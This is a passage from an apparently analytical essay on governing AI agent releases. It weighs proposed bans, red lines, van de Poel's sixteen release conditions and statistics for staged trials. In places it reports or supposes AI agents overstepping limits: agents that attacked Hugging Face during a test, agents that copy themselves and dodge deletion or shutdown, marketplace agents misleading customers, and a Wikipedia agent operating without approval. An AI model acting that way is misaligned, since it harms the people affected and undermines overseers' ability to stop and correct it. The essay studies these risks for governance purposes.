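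The evidence is harder to get than this suggests, because an agent that chooses among ten actions at each step can take 10 billion different sequences of ten actions and 100 billion of eleven. Nobody can test them all, and a sample is likely to miss the rare dangerous ones. Osogami accepts that the length of a sequence does not measure risk directly. He argues only that longer sequences give an agent more ways to do harm, and he presents the limit on length as a starting point for research.

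Developers could also manipulate the count. Osogami would let them count only actions with outside effects and define what one action is. A developer could then put the sending of 500 e-mails into a single function called "run campaign" and count it as one action. A regulator would therefore have to check the definitions as carefully as the limit.

Osogami would count a group's connected actions together, so 100 cooperating agents taking 50 steps each would use up 5,000 steps. He has no solution for agents that start cooperating by chance, as strangers' agents would in the open marketplace. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they attacked Hugging Face, so their operator would have had no reason to add up their steps.

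This is the least absolute of the proposed bans because the limit rises as evidence accumulates. Osogami says this ban would slow the spread of autonomous agents, and intends that effect.

### A small chance of ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes that nobody should take an action suspected of causing severe worldwide harm to people's health or the environment without near-certainty, based on science, that it is safe. The burden of proof would fall on whoever proposes the action. Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, such as human extinction. According to *Precautionary principle*, the New England Complex Systems Institute's summary of this work, the reason for the rule is that no benefit can outweigh even a small chance of ruin if ruin counts as an infinite loss.

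The argument does not depend on the harm being infinite, because small chances of ruin add up when people keep taking them. With a 1% chance of ruin each year, the chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Taking a 0.1% chance 1,000 times leads to about the same result. A world that approves 20 technologies, each with a 0.1% chance of ruin per year, takes that chance 1,000 times in 50 years. A regulator who looks at each technology separately could approve all 20 because 0.1% seems small, without considering the combined risk.

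These figures assume that the yearly danger stays the same. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year as people learn to control the technology, the chance of avoiding ruin forever is about 90%. If it halves each year, the chance is about 98%. Those are still terrible odds for the survival of humanity, but they show that the case for a ban is strongest where people cannot reduce the danger.

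Experience alone can't provide near-certainty. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a disaster, one can be 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below 3/*n* per trial. Showing that a yearly risk is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 years without a disaster. People also have to know why the harm cannot spread, as they do with the office assistant, which can lose only the money and data its employer lets it reach.

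Taleb and colleagues apply their rule to genetically modified crops, which they think could cause global harm, but not to nuclear energy, whose harms they consider comparatively limited and well understood. The choice of crops was controversial. In the feared chain of events, as summarised by Parrott Lab, a crop-science laboratory at the University of Georgia, a modified gene makes one crop so attractive that the whole world grows it, and then a disease destroys it and people starve. The laboratory objects that this ignores biological constraints. A blog post, *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), calls the mathematics rigorous but the argument too absolute and "biologically naive". Multiplying probabilities does not show that a path to ruin exists.

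For AI agents, the proposed paths differ in how many steps they need. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a long path to human extinction in which nobody intends to kill anyone. AI systems take over business correspondence and then most jobs, machines become the main producers and consumers, and solar panels replace farmland until people cannot get food. The marketplace of self-funding agents resembles an early stage of this scenario. But people could change course at many points, and the paper presents the scenario as a possibility without estimating its likelihood.

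AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) compares artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most tasks as well as a human expert, to an invasive species such as the cane toad. The essay argues that AGI could earn money, rent servers and copy itself, so it opposes developing AGI unless people can definitely keep it under control. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) points out that computer worms, which are far simpler programs, have long spread and avoided detection.

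Unlike cane toads, a copying agent needs to rent servers, so hosting companies can find and delete its copies. Suppose the agent doubles in number every month, so that one copy becomes 4,096 in a year. If the companies delete 40% of the copies each month, there are about nine after a year, but the number is still growing. If they delete more than half, it shrinks. Containment is therefore possible in principle, but it depends on a detection rate that nobody can know before the agent starts to hide. The cane toad comparison also fits a future expert-level system better than a clumsy agent that needs expensive hardware for every copy.

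### Does precaution forbid everything?

Taleb and colleagues' rule is a strong version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting without proof of harm. Under a weak version, lack of proof is no reason to refuse protection. Governments adopted this version in the 1992 Rio Declaration for cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version allows a government to act early but doesn't oblige it to ban anything. Under a strong version, nobody may take an action until they have shown that it is safe.

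Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a health ministry is considering an agent that sends ambulances to emergencies. The agent might make fatal mistakes, so the principle forbids using it. But nobody has proved that going without it is safe either, since ambulances may arrive later and patients may die. The principle seems to give clear guidance only to someone who ignores the risks of one option.

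One reply is to apply the strong version only to catastrophes, as Taleb and colleagues do and as Sunstein himself suggests in a more moderate form. We would then judge the ambulance agent in the ordinary way, by comparing lives saved and lost. This works well unless both options risk catastrophe. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance each year of a pandemic that ends civilisation. A network of agents would halve that risk by detecting outbreaks early, but would add a 0.05% annual chance of ruin. With the agents, the total risk is 0.15% a year, and the chance of surviving a century rises from 82% to 86%. Someone who cared only about avoiding ruin should therefore release the agents, even though they could cause it.

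The philosopher Daniel Steel gives another reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires precautions to be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also forbid it. It is efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

If a government bans any system for which scientists can describe a credible way of killing millions of people, then to be consistent it has to ask whether the ban itself could credibly kill millions too. An opponent of a ban on agents that copy themselves might argue that a hostile country would build them first and use them in a war, but the opponent would need evidence as good as the government's. A ban on all AI agents would fail the efficiency test, because banning only those that spread without permission gives the same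 protection against copying and still allows the office assistant.

Steel's approach answers Sunstein's objection only if the standard of evidence is reasonably demanding. If any imaginable disaster counts as credible, someone can imagine one that results from the ban, and the principle forbids everything again.

### Red lines

Governments could list specific things that AI systems may not do and that people may not use them to do, instead of starting from a general feature of dangerous systems. The World Economic Forum (2025) calls these "red lines". Its examples include unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and enabling the development of weapons of mass destruction, and it notes that no list will be complete.

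The best-known campaign to prohibit some AI developments outright is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. They launched it at the United Nations in September 2025 and asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people support it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

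The campaign leaves the exact lines to scientists and diplomats, but two of its examples are relevant to the three cases. One would prohibit systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". The other, the "termination principle", would prohibit developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of them.

The campaign sets no condition for lifting these bans, because it defines red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its wording on replication nevertheless makes an exception for authorised copying. If the copying agent's owner clicks "allow" once, it isn't clear whether that authorises one copy or all 4,096.

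To enforce its red lines, the campaign proposes a treaty, national regulators and an international body that would inspect AI systems as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. It points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention led to the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. A ban on possessing an AI system would be harder to verify than a ban on chemical weapons, because inspectors can weigh chemicals but can't prove that nobody has kept a copy of a program. Inspectors could more easily verify a ban on development, by checking that a company's data centres don't train prohibited systems. They could also check that its off switch works.

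Banning development in one country might also push it abroad. Suppose a country bans 40 risky projects. If half shut down and the other 20 move to countries with weaker rules, where each is twice as dangerous, the total danger is unchanged. A national ban on the marketplace would still protect local customers, but an agent that copies itself can reach the country from anywhere. The campaigners therefore want an international agreement, although that is the hardest kind to get.

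The campaign says it held six workshops in five countries in its first six months. Participants kept naming the same six areas of unacceptable risk, including loss of control, offensive hacking and autonomous weapons. The campaign hoped, by the end of 2026, for either a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement launching treaty negotiations.

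Diplomats were far from either at the end of November. Countries agreed on 21 November to spend two more years working on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, without committing themselves to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Three days later, the UN secretary-general asked for AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That deadline is almost a year later than the campaign's.

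A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from the United States and the European Union. The Russian diplomat quoted in CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) stressed access for developing countries and the danger of monopolies rather than prohibiting particular systems. The draft also leaves out military uses.

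Narrower agreements have been easier to reach. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up a product or admit inspectors.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, cites risks ranging from unemployment to human extinction. The institute reports more than 71,000 signatures.

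Unlike the red lines, governments could lift this ban once scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the project. The statement sets no numerical threshold for either condition. If 70% of AI researchers called a design safe and 30% thought it could kill everyone, some people would call that a broad consensus, while others would be horrified. It also doesn't specify who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

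Scientific consensus may be impossible to reach if Cohen and colleagues are right about testing. Researchers could not get their evidence from trials of the finished system, so they would need a convincing theory of why it stays under control. Without one, the ban, though worded as temporary, would be permanent in practice.

The condition on public support seems far from met. Thezvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Organisers choose how to word their questions, so an independent poll might find a smaller gap.

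A ban on superintelligence would give up whatever it might contribute to medicine or science. The organisers reply that less capable AI tools can still help with pressing problems. This is persuasive for the next few years, when such tools have plenty left to do, but less so for any diseases that only a superintelligence could cure.

Leading governments show little interest in the ban. CNews reports that at the UN Security Council in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's called for limits and close cooperation. President Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead in AI and intended to stay there. A ban that the leading country did not join would slow only its competitors.

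### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies each proposal to the three cases.

| Ground for a ban | Office assistant | Open marketplace | Copying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can safely test it (Cohen and colleagues) | Allowed, unless its model is a very capable planner | Depends on how well its agents plan | Depends on how well it plans |
| People have no control (Mitchell and colleagues) | Allowed | Banned if its agents write and run their own code | Banned, unless copying is a ready-made function |
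| Too many unsupervised steps (Osogami) | Allowed if the steps between approvals stay within the limit | Banned beyond the limit, if anyone can count the steps | Banned beyond the limit, with all copies counted together |
| Possible ruin (Taleb and colleagues) | Allowed | Disputed | Banned if it could spread worldwide |
| Example red lines (*Global Call for AI Red Lines*) | Allowed | Banned if nobody can shut it down | Banned without human authorisation |
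| Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless it is superintelligent |

The proposals disagree most about the marketplace. Nearly all of them judge one system at a time, but the danger of a marketplace may come from which agents multiply. Suppose a marketplace opens with 10,000 agents, of which 100 mislead their customers. A regulator who inspected them that day would find 99% of them honest. The honest agents just cover their costs, and their number stays the same. The misleading ones earn more, so people add 20% more of them each month. After 25 months there are about 9,500 misleading agents, almost half the market, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

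That is a good reason to monitor such a marketplace closely but a weak reason to prohibit it. The danger comes largely from agents that nobody is responsible for or can switch off. If every agent had an owner who could close its account, the termination principle would no longer apply, and most of the steps leading to ruin would depend on people ignoring the problem for years.

Most of the proposals would ban the copying agent, but the ban needs careful wording. The case for prohibition is strongest for agents that can copy themselves onto other people's computers without permission and continue after their developer tries to stop them. Few legitimate products need that ability, so banning it would do little harm even if the fear of ruin turned out to be exaggerated. A broader ban could also prohibit useful programs. For example, a company might use a program that copies itself to the company's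 own 200 computers to install security repairs, with staff who can stop it at any time. Banning that program would not improve safety, because it spreads only where its owner allows.

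## On what conditions should a release be permitted?

None of the proposed bans would cover an ordinary office assistant, and most would allow far more. The question for these permitted agents is what developers and operators must do in return for permission. Van de Poel gives the most complete list of conditions, which he adapted from the rules for medical experiments on people. Other researchers have turned his list into guidance for schools and workplaces, and AI companies and governments have been developing more technical requirements.

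### How the conditions were derived

Van de Poel started with three documents that govern research on people: the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors; the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki; and the Common Rule, which covers research funded by the US government. He labelled each article in them with one or more of four principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respect for autonomy (people's ability to decide for themselves) and justice.

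The four principles covered almost everything in the codes. Van de Poel added responsibility as a fifth label because the codes also stated, in two places, who must carry out a duty. The Nuremberg Code contained nothing on justice. He says this is because the code arose from wartime atrocities and nobody has revised it since, and he infers that even the basic principles may change over time.

Grouping similar articles left 32 specific rules. Some apply to technology almost unchanged, such as the rule that researchers must be able to end the experiment. Van de Poel replaced others, including individual consent. Doctors can ask each patient for consent, but nobody can ask everyone a new technology might affect, so he set conditions on information, approval and influence instead.

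He dropped eight rules as not applicable, including the two that require researchers to register their studies in a public database and publish the results. Dropping these two seems a mistake for AI agents. Most products in the AI Agent Index disclose no internal safety results. A developer could monitor its agent carefully, tell users about the main risks and still withhold its findings from competitors who are about to make the same error.

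### The sixteen conditions

Suppose a company wants to release an agent that negotiates rents for tenants. Seven conditions concern avoiding harm:

1. *The company first uses other reasonable ways of learning about the risks.* It tries the agent in simulated negotiations before anyone's home depends on the result.
2. *Someone monitors the effects and protects privacy.* The company tracks the rents people agree on, without keeping more of their financial details than it needs.
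3. *The people in charge can change or stop the release, and are willing to.* A company that earns most of its income from the agent may have an off switch and never use it.
4. *The company contains the risks as far as is reasonable.* The agent can propose a rent but cannot sign a lease.
5. *The release grows in deliberate steps.* Two hundred tenants use the agent before 20,000 do.
6. *The arrangement stays flexible and avoids lock-in.* Landlords continue to accept offers from tenants who have no agent.
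7. *The release does not undermine resilience.* The city keeps its advice office for tenants open, so that people have somewhere to go if the agent fails in a way nobody expected.

The last three draw heavily on work on planning and technology. The philosopher Karl Popper favoured small social reforms because people can learn from their errors. Collingridge, who described the control dilemma, stressed flexibility. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that efforts to prevent foreseen dangers often weaken people's ability to cope with unforeseen ones, which is why van de Poel wants resilience as well as containment.

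Two conditions concern doing good:

8. *It is reasonable to expect social benefits.* The company explains why tenants in general should gain, including those who negotiate for themselves.
9. *Responsibilities are clear.* Everyone knows who handles complaints, who evaluates the results and who can end the release. Otherwise the model's developer, the company and the tenant can each blame the others.

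Four conditions concern autonomy:

10. *The people involved know about the release.* This includes landlords, who did not choose the agent but have to deal with it.
11. *A democratically legitimate body approves it.* This might be the city council.
12. *The people involved can influence it.* Tenants and landlords have a say in whether the agent may bluff about competing offers, for example.
13. *They can withdraw.* A landlord can insist on negotiating with a person.

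Three conditions concern justice:

14. *Vulnerable people stay out of the release, get extra protection or benefit particularly from it.* A person checks every message the agent sends for a tenant who is facing eviction.
15. *Risks and benefits are fairly distributed.* Tenants without the agent do not end up paying for the discounts of those who have it.
16. *Harm is reversible, or the victims get compensation.* If the agent pushes too hard and the tenant loses the flat, the company pays for temporary housing.

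The last five conditions also protect minorities. A council might approve a release that benefits most residents but harms a few, so van de Poel gives those few some influence, a way to withdraw and a claim to fair treatment.

### Why benefit need not outweigh risk

The medical codes require a study's expected benefits to justify its risks. Van de Poel requires only a reasonable expectation of some benefit, because weighing benefits against risks takes fairly accurate knowledge of both.

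Suppose the rent agent is expected to save tenants €10 million a year but might disrupt the housing market, at a cost of €100 million. If the chance of disruption is 1% a year, the benefit is ten times the average loss. If the chance is 20%, the benefit is half the average loss. Before anyone has experience with such agents, nobody can say which figure is closer to the true risk, so the ratio mostly reflects the assumptions of whoever calculates it.

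Van de Poel's condition 8 requires that an experimental technology can be expected to bring some benefit, although companies may usually sell useless products as long as they hurt nobody. He argues that an experimental technology always carries a possibility of unknown harm, and that exposing people to this is acceptable only if they can expect something in return. This is convincing, but the standard is low because nearly every company can describe some plausible benefit. Condition 8 will therefore stop few releases, and most of the protection has to come from the other fifteen conditions.

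These conditions are *defeasible* duties, meaning each is binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it. For example, a bank that uses an agent to detect fraud should normally inform everyone involved, but it can't explain the method to the fraudsters. Van de Poel also expects people to revise the conditions as they gain experience with them. He rejects using them as a checklist because no list can settle every question about a new technology in advance, and pretending that one could would repeat the overconfidence he criticises in conventional risk forecasts.

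This makes the framework honest but hard to use, because an official reviewing an application needs to know what evidence to request and when to refer the case to someone else.

### Versions for schools and workplaces

The most practical version so far is for education. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, including van de Poel, 2025) sorts the sixteen conditions into four procedures. The requirements depend on the program's level of automation, on a scale of six. At level 2, a program might show which pupils are struggling while the teacher makes every decision. From level 4, the teacher sometimes leaves the program unsupervised, and at level 6 the program controls everything.

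| Procedure | Level 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual testing | Recommended | Recommended | Required | Required |
| Detecting side effects | Pupils and teachers can easily report problems | Same as level 2 | Researchers actively ask about problems | Same as levels 4 and 5 |
| Explaining why it should work | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Democratic oversight | An ethics committee and a council of students and staff | Either body can refer the case to a public committee | Same as level 3 | Referral is compulsory |

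Gradual testing has three stages: small trials of a prototype, an experiment in real classrooms, and a larger experiment with a representative sample of pupils. Researchers also have to register in advance why they expect the program to work, who is responsible for what, and when they would stop. Under this stricter version of condition 8, good results from an earlier trial are not enough, because the pupils may have improved for some other reason.

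Under this grading, a simple teaching aid avoids the scrutiny that an automated tutor needs, but the level of automation is a poor measure of harm. A spelling game at level 6 may do less damage than a level 2 program that advises a head teacher on which pupils to expel. Dekker and colleagues concede that the scale is crude and that they have not tested the procedures in practice. The public committee would also be new in most countries. They model the committee on the American system for biological research, where local committees can refer risky proposals to a national body that holds public hearings.

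These procedures are for researchers and ethics committees, so a company that sells directly to schools could avoid them. Dekker and colleagues therefore want schools to demand evidence of benefits and side effects before they buy.

In *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues (2023) instead ask what is distinctively good and bad about work. On their account, a new technology should not give employers more power over staff, worsen working conditions, prevent people from learning, overload them or invade their privacy. It should leave room for purpose, good relations with colleagues, new skills, recognition and autonomy, or increase them if possible.

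Hosseini and colleagues' main case is Amazon's warehouses, where serious injury rates between 2016 and 2019 were 50% higher at sites with robots than at those without. They suggest that the robots brought goods faster, so people had to lift faster and their muscles had less time to rest. The comparison doesn't prove this, since the two groups of warehouses may have differed in other ways. But it shows why an employer should measure what happens to the staff as well as how well the machine works.

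The same applies to software. If an agent answers all the easy customer enquiries, the staff may spend the whole day on angry callers. The agent would get excellent results in a test, even though the staff's job would become harder and perhaps less worth doing.

Hosseini and colleagues cover responsibility, autonomy and justice only briefly. They endorse the right to withdraw but leave it out of their summary table, and it is the hardest right to guarantee at work. They note that employees may feel obliged to join officially voluntary tracking schemes. The table also omits gradual scaling and the ability to stop, so an employer would need to use it together with van de Poel's conditions. It doesn't cover customers or other people outside the workplace.

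### Ten technical principles

In July 2026, researchers, AI companies and government bodies set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, based on official guidance and on what leading developers already do:

- *Least privilege:* an agent gets only the access that its current task requires.
- *Traceable identity:* others can establish which agent acted, and for whom.
- *Auditability:* secure records allow investigators to reconstruct its actions.
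- *Validated deployment:* the agent passes tests suited to its powers before release.
- *Adversarial resilience:* it can withstand attacks and recover from them.
- *Multi-agent stability:* groups of agents do not fail through their interactions.
- *Runtime assurance:* the agent continues to behave as it did when it was approved.
- *Interruptibility:* people can pause, redirect or stop it and reverse its actions, and the agent cannot prevent this.
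- *Legibility:* people can understand why it acted.
- *Human oversight:* people make the decisions at set points, depending on what is at stake.

Validated deployment comes closest to a rule for deciding which agents to release. The evidence an agent needs depends on how independently it works, how sensitive its field is and what it can do. A rent agent that only suggests offers would need less testing than one that can sign leases. Developers build realistic tests, operators decide how much independence to allow, and outside evaluators check the results. The operator also needs criteria for updating or withdrawing the agent after release. Amazon's cloud business, for example, recommends starting with compulsory human oversight and designing systems that automatically reduce their autonomy after a security problem.

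For multi-agent stability, developers set rules for how agents share information and pass on work. Operators then test the agents together, even if each one has passed on its own. They look for errors that spread or accumulate, faults that many agents share because they run on the same model, and feedback loops. They can limit how many agents run at once, how far one agent can delegate to another, and how much damage a single fault can do.

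This principle addresses the main weakness of single-agent tests, but its methods are among the least developed of the ten. Companies may have to reveal commercial secrets to test competing products together. The principle also sets no pass mark, so one regulator might accept a market that fails in one simulation in 100 while another rejects it.

The ten principles are much more specific about attacks, identity and interactions between agents than the sixteen conditions are. But they don't require that anyone benefit, that affected people have a say or that victims be compensated. They also don't cover harm that spreads through society to people who had no part in running the agent, or agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goal. The rent agent could satisfy all ten even if landlords raise the advertised rent for everyone and only tenants with an agent negotiate it back down.

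*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* proposes, as a simpler starting point, that an agent may do nothing that would be illegal for its user. This rule is easy to explain and would exclude fraud without a new list. It would not help with the rents, since landlords can usually advertise a flat at a higher price legally. The article acknowledges that the law sometimes does not cover a case or is unclear, for example when an agent gives personal medical advice to an anxious user.

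### Wikipedia's entry test for bots

Wikipedia has used written admission criteria for many years. A bot's operator files a public request describing the task and must show that the bot is harmless and useful, follows the site's policies, explains its edits and does not waste computing resources. In *Bot policy/Archive 25* (2011), from Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, an editor quotes a further requirement that a bot "performs only tasks for which there is consensus". The editor adds that the Bot Approvals Group, the volunteers who decide on requests, does not determine the consensus. Operators must show the group that the site's policies support the task.

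A member of the group then usually authorises a short trial, limited to a set number of edits or days. People watch the bot, and the operator repairs its mistakes. If problems appear, the group can order another trial.

Approval can also lapse. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot loses its authorisation if neither it nor its operator has been active for two years. The operator gets a week's notice, and an operator who returns later has to file a new request. This stops permissions from remaining valid when nobody is looking after the bot.

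The system works partly because mistakes in an experiment on Wikipedia are easy to correct. The site keeps every version of an article, so an editor can restore the old one in seconds, and a single community controls the whole site. When an agent sends money or a private e-mail, no one can undo it this way.

Wikipedia has since tightened its rules on AI-generated text. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that editors overwhelmingly supported a new guideline in March, in a discussion with more than 40 participants. The new guideline bans text generated by language models from both new and existing articles, whereas the earlier one only banned generating whole articles from scratch. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

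An agent that writes articles therefore can't meet the consensus requirement, however well it performs in a trial. The new guideline concerns text, so it leaves open whether an agent could get approval for maintenance work such as repairing links. Neither rule stops an operator who never applies for approval. TomWikiAssist, the agent that complained about a human editor, was working without approval, and editors could block it only after they noticed it.

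### Judging an open marketplace

The open marketplace from the discussion of bans, where anyone can add an agent that sells services, is a harder case. Suppose the company behind it has tested 1,000 agents in simulation and now plans to open the site to a whole country on one day. The table applies the sixteen conditions to this plan.

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Other ways of learning first | Failed | The company skipped a small trial with real customers |
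| 2. Monitoring and privacy | Met | It records every action, and an outside auditor tracks complaints and prices without seeing names |
| 3. Ability and willingness to stop | Unknown | It can close the site, but has not said what would make it do so |
| 4. Containment | Failed | No sale can exceed €200, but the agents can write to anyone on the internet |
| 5. Deliberate steps | Failed | The whole country gets access at once |
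| 6. Flexibility, no lock-in | Unknown | Human sellers may have gone out of business by the time the site closes |
| 7. Resilience | Unknown | Nobody has checked how many agents run on the same model and could fail together |
| 8. Expected benefit | Met | Small firms could get cheap translation and bookkeeping |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Failed | Agents keep running after their owners have forgotten them |
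| 10. Information | Failed | Buyers know they are dealing with agents, but other people the agents contact do not |
| 11. Democratic approval | Failed | No public body has considered the plan |
| 12. Influence | Failed | The company alone sets the rules |
| 13. Withdrawal | Failed | Buyers can leave, but a human translator cannot opt out of the competition |
| 14. Vulnerable people | Failed | Customers who are easily misled get no extra protection |
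| 15. Fair distribution | Unknown | Nobody has estimated what human sellers would lose |
| 16. Reversal or compensation | Met | The company can cancel sales, and a fund pays customers and outsiders for other losses |

The plan meets three conditions and fails nine, and four are unknown. A regulator should refuse it in this form. But the company could correct eight of the nine failures without giving up the idea:

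- It starts with 500 customers in one city, after the city council has approved and announced the trial (conditions 1, 5, 10 and 11).
- The agents can contact only customers of the marketplace, which also means that nobody else receives messages from them (conditions 4 and 10).
- Every agent has a named owner who must confirm each month that it should keep running (condition 9).
- Buyers and human sellers elect a panel that can change the rules (condition 12).
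- Customers who need help can have a person check their purchases (condition 14).

The revised plan meets eleven conditions and fails one. The trial could answer some open questions, such as how much work human translators lose. The city council may reasonably permit the trial, even though the company's willingness to stop will remain uncertain until it has something to lose by stopping.

The remaining failure is condition 13. No redesign would let the translators opt out, because any new competitor affects existing sellers. If a failed condition always meant refusal, neither this kind of marketplace nor an ordinary shop could open. The council's decision is fairly easy here because the trial is small and the translators can claim compensation, but other cases are harder.

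### When a large benefit conflicts with a failed condition

Suppose one of the marketplace's agents interprets for hospital patients who don't speak the local language. The company says that nationwide use would prevent 30 deaths a year, and that starting in one city would delay nationwide use by a year. Because van de Poel's conditions are defeasible, a benefit this large might justify skipping the gradual approach, but the framework doesn't specify how large the benefit must be. One official could permit the release and another refuse it, and both could claim to have applied the conditions correctly.

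One solution is to make every condition compulsory, as the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his colleagues do for clinical trials. Their eight principles are each necessary and together sufficient. This approach is clearer, but it suits van de Poel's list less well because some useful releases can never meet conditions like 13.

Counting how many conditions a release meets is no better. A release that people can't influence and a release that nobody can stop would both score 15 out of 16, although the second is far more dangerous. A regulator could give more weight to the ability to stop a release, but would then have to decide how many points it is worth compared with 30 lives. That would bring back the kind of calculation van de Poel wanted to avoid.

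His reason for avoiding it also casts doubt on the claimed benefit. If people know too little about a technology to estimate its risks, they may also know too little to promise that it will save 30 lives a year. A forecast from the company that wants to sell the agent should therefore rarely be enough to set a condition aside. Results from hospitals that have already used the agent would be a much better reason to do so.

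The Declaration of Helsinki has a rule that van de Poel left out. It allows patients to receive an unproven but promising treatment when no effective one exists. A similar rule could let hospitals with no interpreters use the interpreting agent immediately, while the others wait for the results of the trial. If the hospitals without interpreters account for 24 of the 30 deaths, the country gets 80% of the benefit in the first year without a general release. The patients who go first also have the least to lose, since they would otherwise have no interpreter.

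Where no such compromise is possible, containment, the ability to stop, and reversal or compensation should be harder to override than other conditions, because they limit the damage if the official has misjudged the benefit. If the agent saves nobody, a country that can switch it off loses only some time and money. Skipping a consultation wrongs the people concerned, but the official can usually still hold one later and change the rules.

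A large enough benefit could justify a release that nobody can stop. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that is unusually good at finding new antibiotics. The company could never withdraw the model, but the drugs might save millions of people. Before permitting the release, a regulator should ask whether the company could achieve most of the benefit by running the model on its own servers and giving laboratories access, since it could still switch the model off.

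## How should a release be staged and monitored, and what should stop it?

Under Van de Poel's conditions, developers should release a technology in deliberate steps, monitor it and be able to stop it, but the conditions don't specify how large the steps should be or what should count as a reason to stop. A plan for a staged release supplies those details. The developer enlarges the release one step at a time, and each step depends on evidence from the one before. The plan also lists stop triggers, which are observations fixed in advance that oblige the operator to halt or shrink the release.

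### Four stages

For example, a developer might hope that a million households will use its shopping agent, which compares prices, bargains with shops and orders groceries. The numbers in the table are invented, but a real plan would need the same kinds of numbers.

| Stage | Who takes part | What the developer measures | What permits the next stage | What forces a return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Up to 10,000 copies, simulated shops, no real money | Wrong orders, the spread of planted false messages, and prices as the number of copies grows | 59 runs without a market collapse, and outside testers who get the same result | A collapse sends the agent back to its designers |
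| Closed trial | 200 volunteers and ten shops that agreed to take part, with a limit of €100 per order | Every order, every human correction and every attempt to use a forbidden tool | 60 days without a severe incident, and a surprise drill in which the off switch works | A severe incident or a forbidden action sends the agent back to simulation |
| Limited public trial | 10,000 households in one town, and a similar town without the agent | The same, plus complaints from shops and the prices that households without an agent pay | 300 days without a severe incident, and prices within 1% of those in the other town | A severe incident, or a price gap above 3%, sends the agent back to the closed trial |
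| Wider release | The number of households at most doubles at each step | The same for each region and version, plus slow changes such as shop closures | A clean period before each doubling | A severe incident halts growth, and a failure of many agents at once returns the release to its previous size |

The developer has to define "severe incident" before the trial starts, for example as a loss above €1,000, a leaked home address or an injury. Otherwise the people who want to reach the next stage will decide afterwards whether an incident was severe.

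The third stage needs the comparison town because it is the first to expose people who never agreed to take part. But simulation also needs containment, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

Whether an agent passes a stage should depend on how it reached its results as well as on the results themselves. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends judging both. For example, an agent that tried to open a customer's bank account before delivering the right groceries should not move on to 10,000 households, even though it completed its task.

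### What a clean trial proves

If each agent-day (one agent working for one day) independently has the same unknown chance *p* of a severe incident, the chance of getting through *n* agent-days without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* agent-days without a severe incident, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*, which is the rule of thumb from the discussion of bans.

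A trial of 10,000 agent-days without a severe incident is compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 severe incidents a day among a million agents. The true rate may also be zero, and the developer can't tell which from this trial. To rule out more than one incident a day among a million agents, the developer needs about 3 million incident-free agent-days. The 10,000 households in the table would provide them in 300 days, and the 200 volunteers would take 41 years.

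The same assurance takes about 4.7 million agent-days if one incident occurs and 6.3 million if two occur. A trial with an incident can still be informative, provided nobody restarts the count without disclosing it.

The same formula shows how fast a release can grow. If a stage runs for *T* days without an incident and the next stage has *k* times as many agents, the next stage could have up to 3*k*/*T* incidents a day, however many agents the first stage had. Growing tenfold after 30 days without an incident could bring up to one incident a day, while doubling could bring up to one every five days. A regulator who would tolerate at most one a month should require 180 days without an incident before each doubling. This calculation uses only evidence from the latest stage, so a long record from earlier stages would allow somewhat faster growth.

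### Why the assurance is usually weaker

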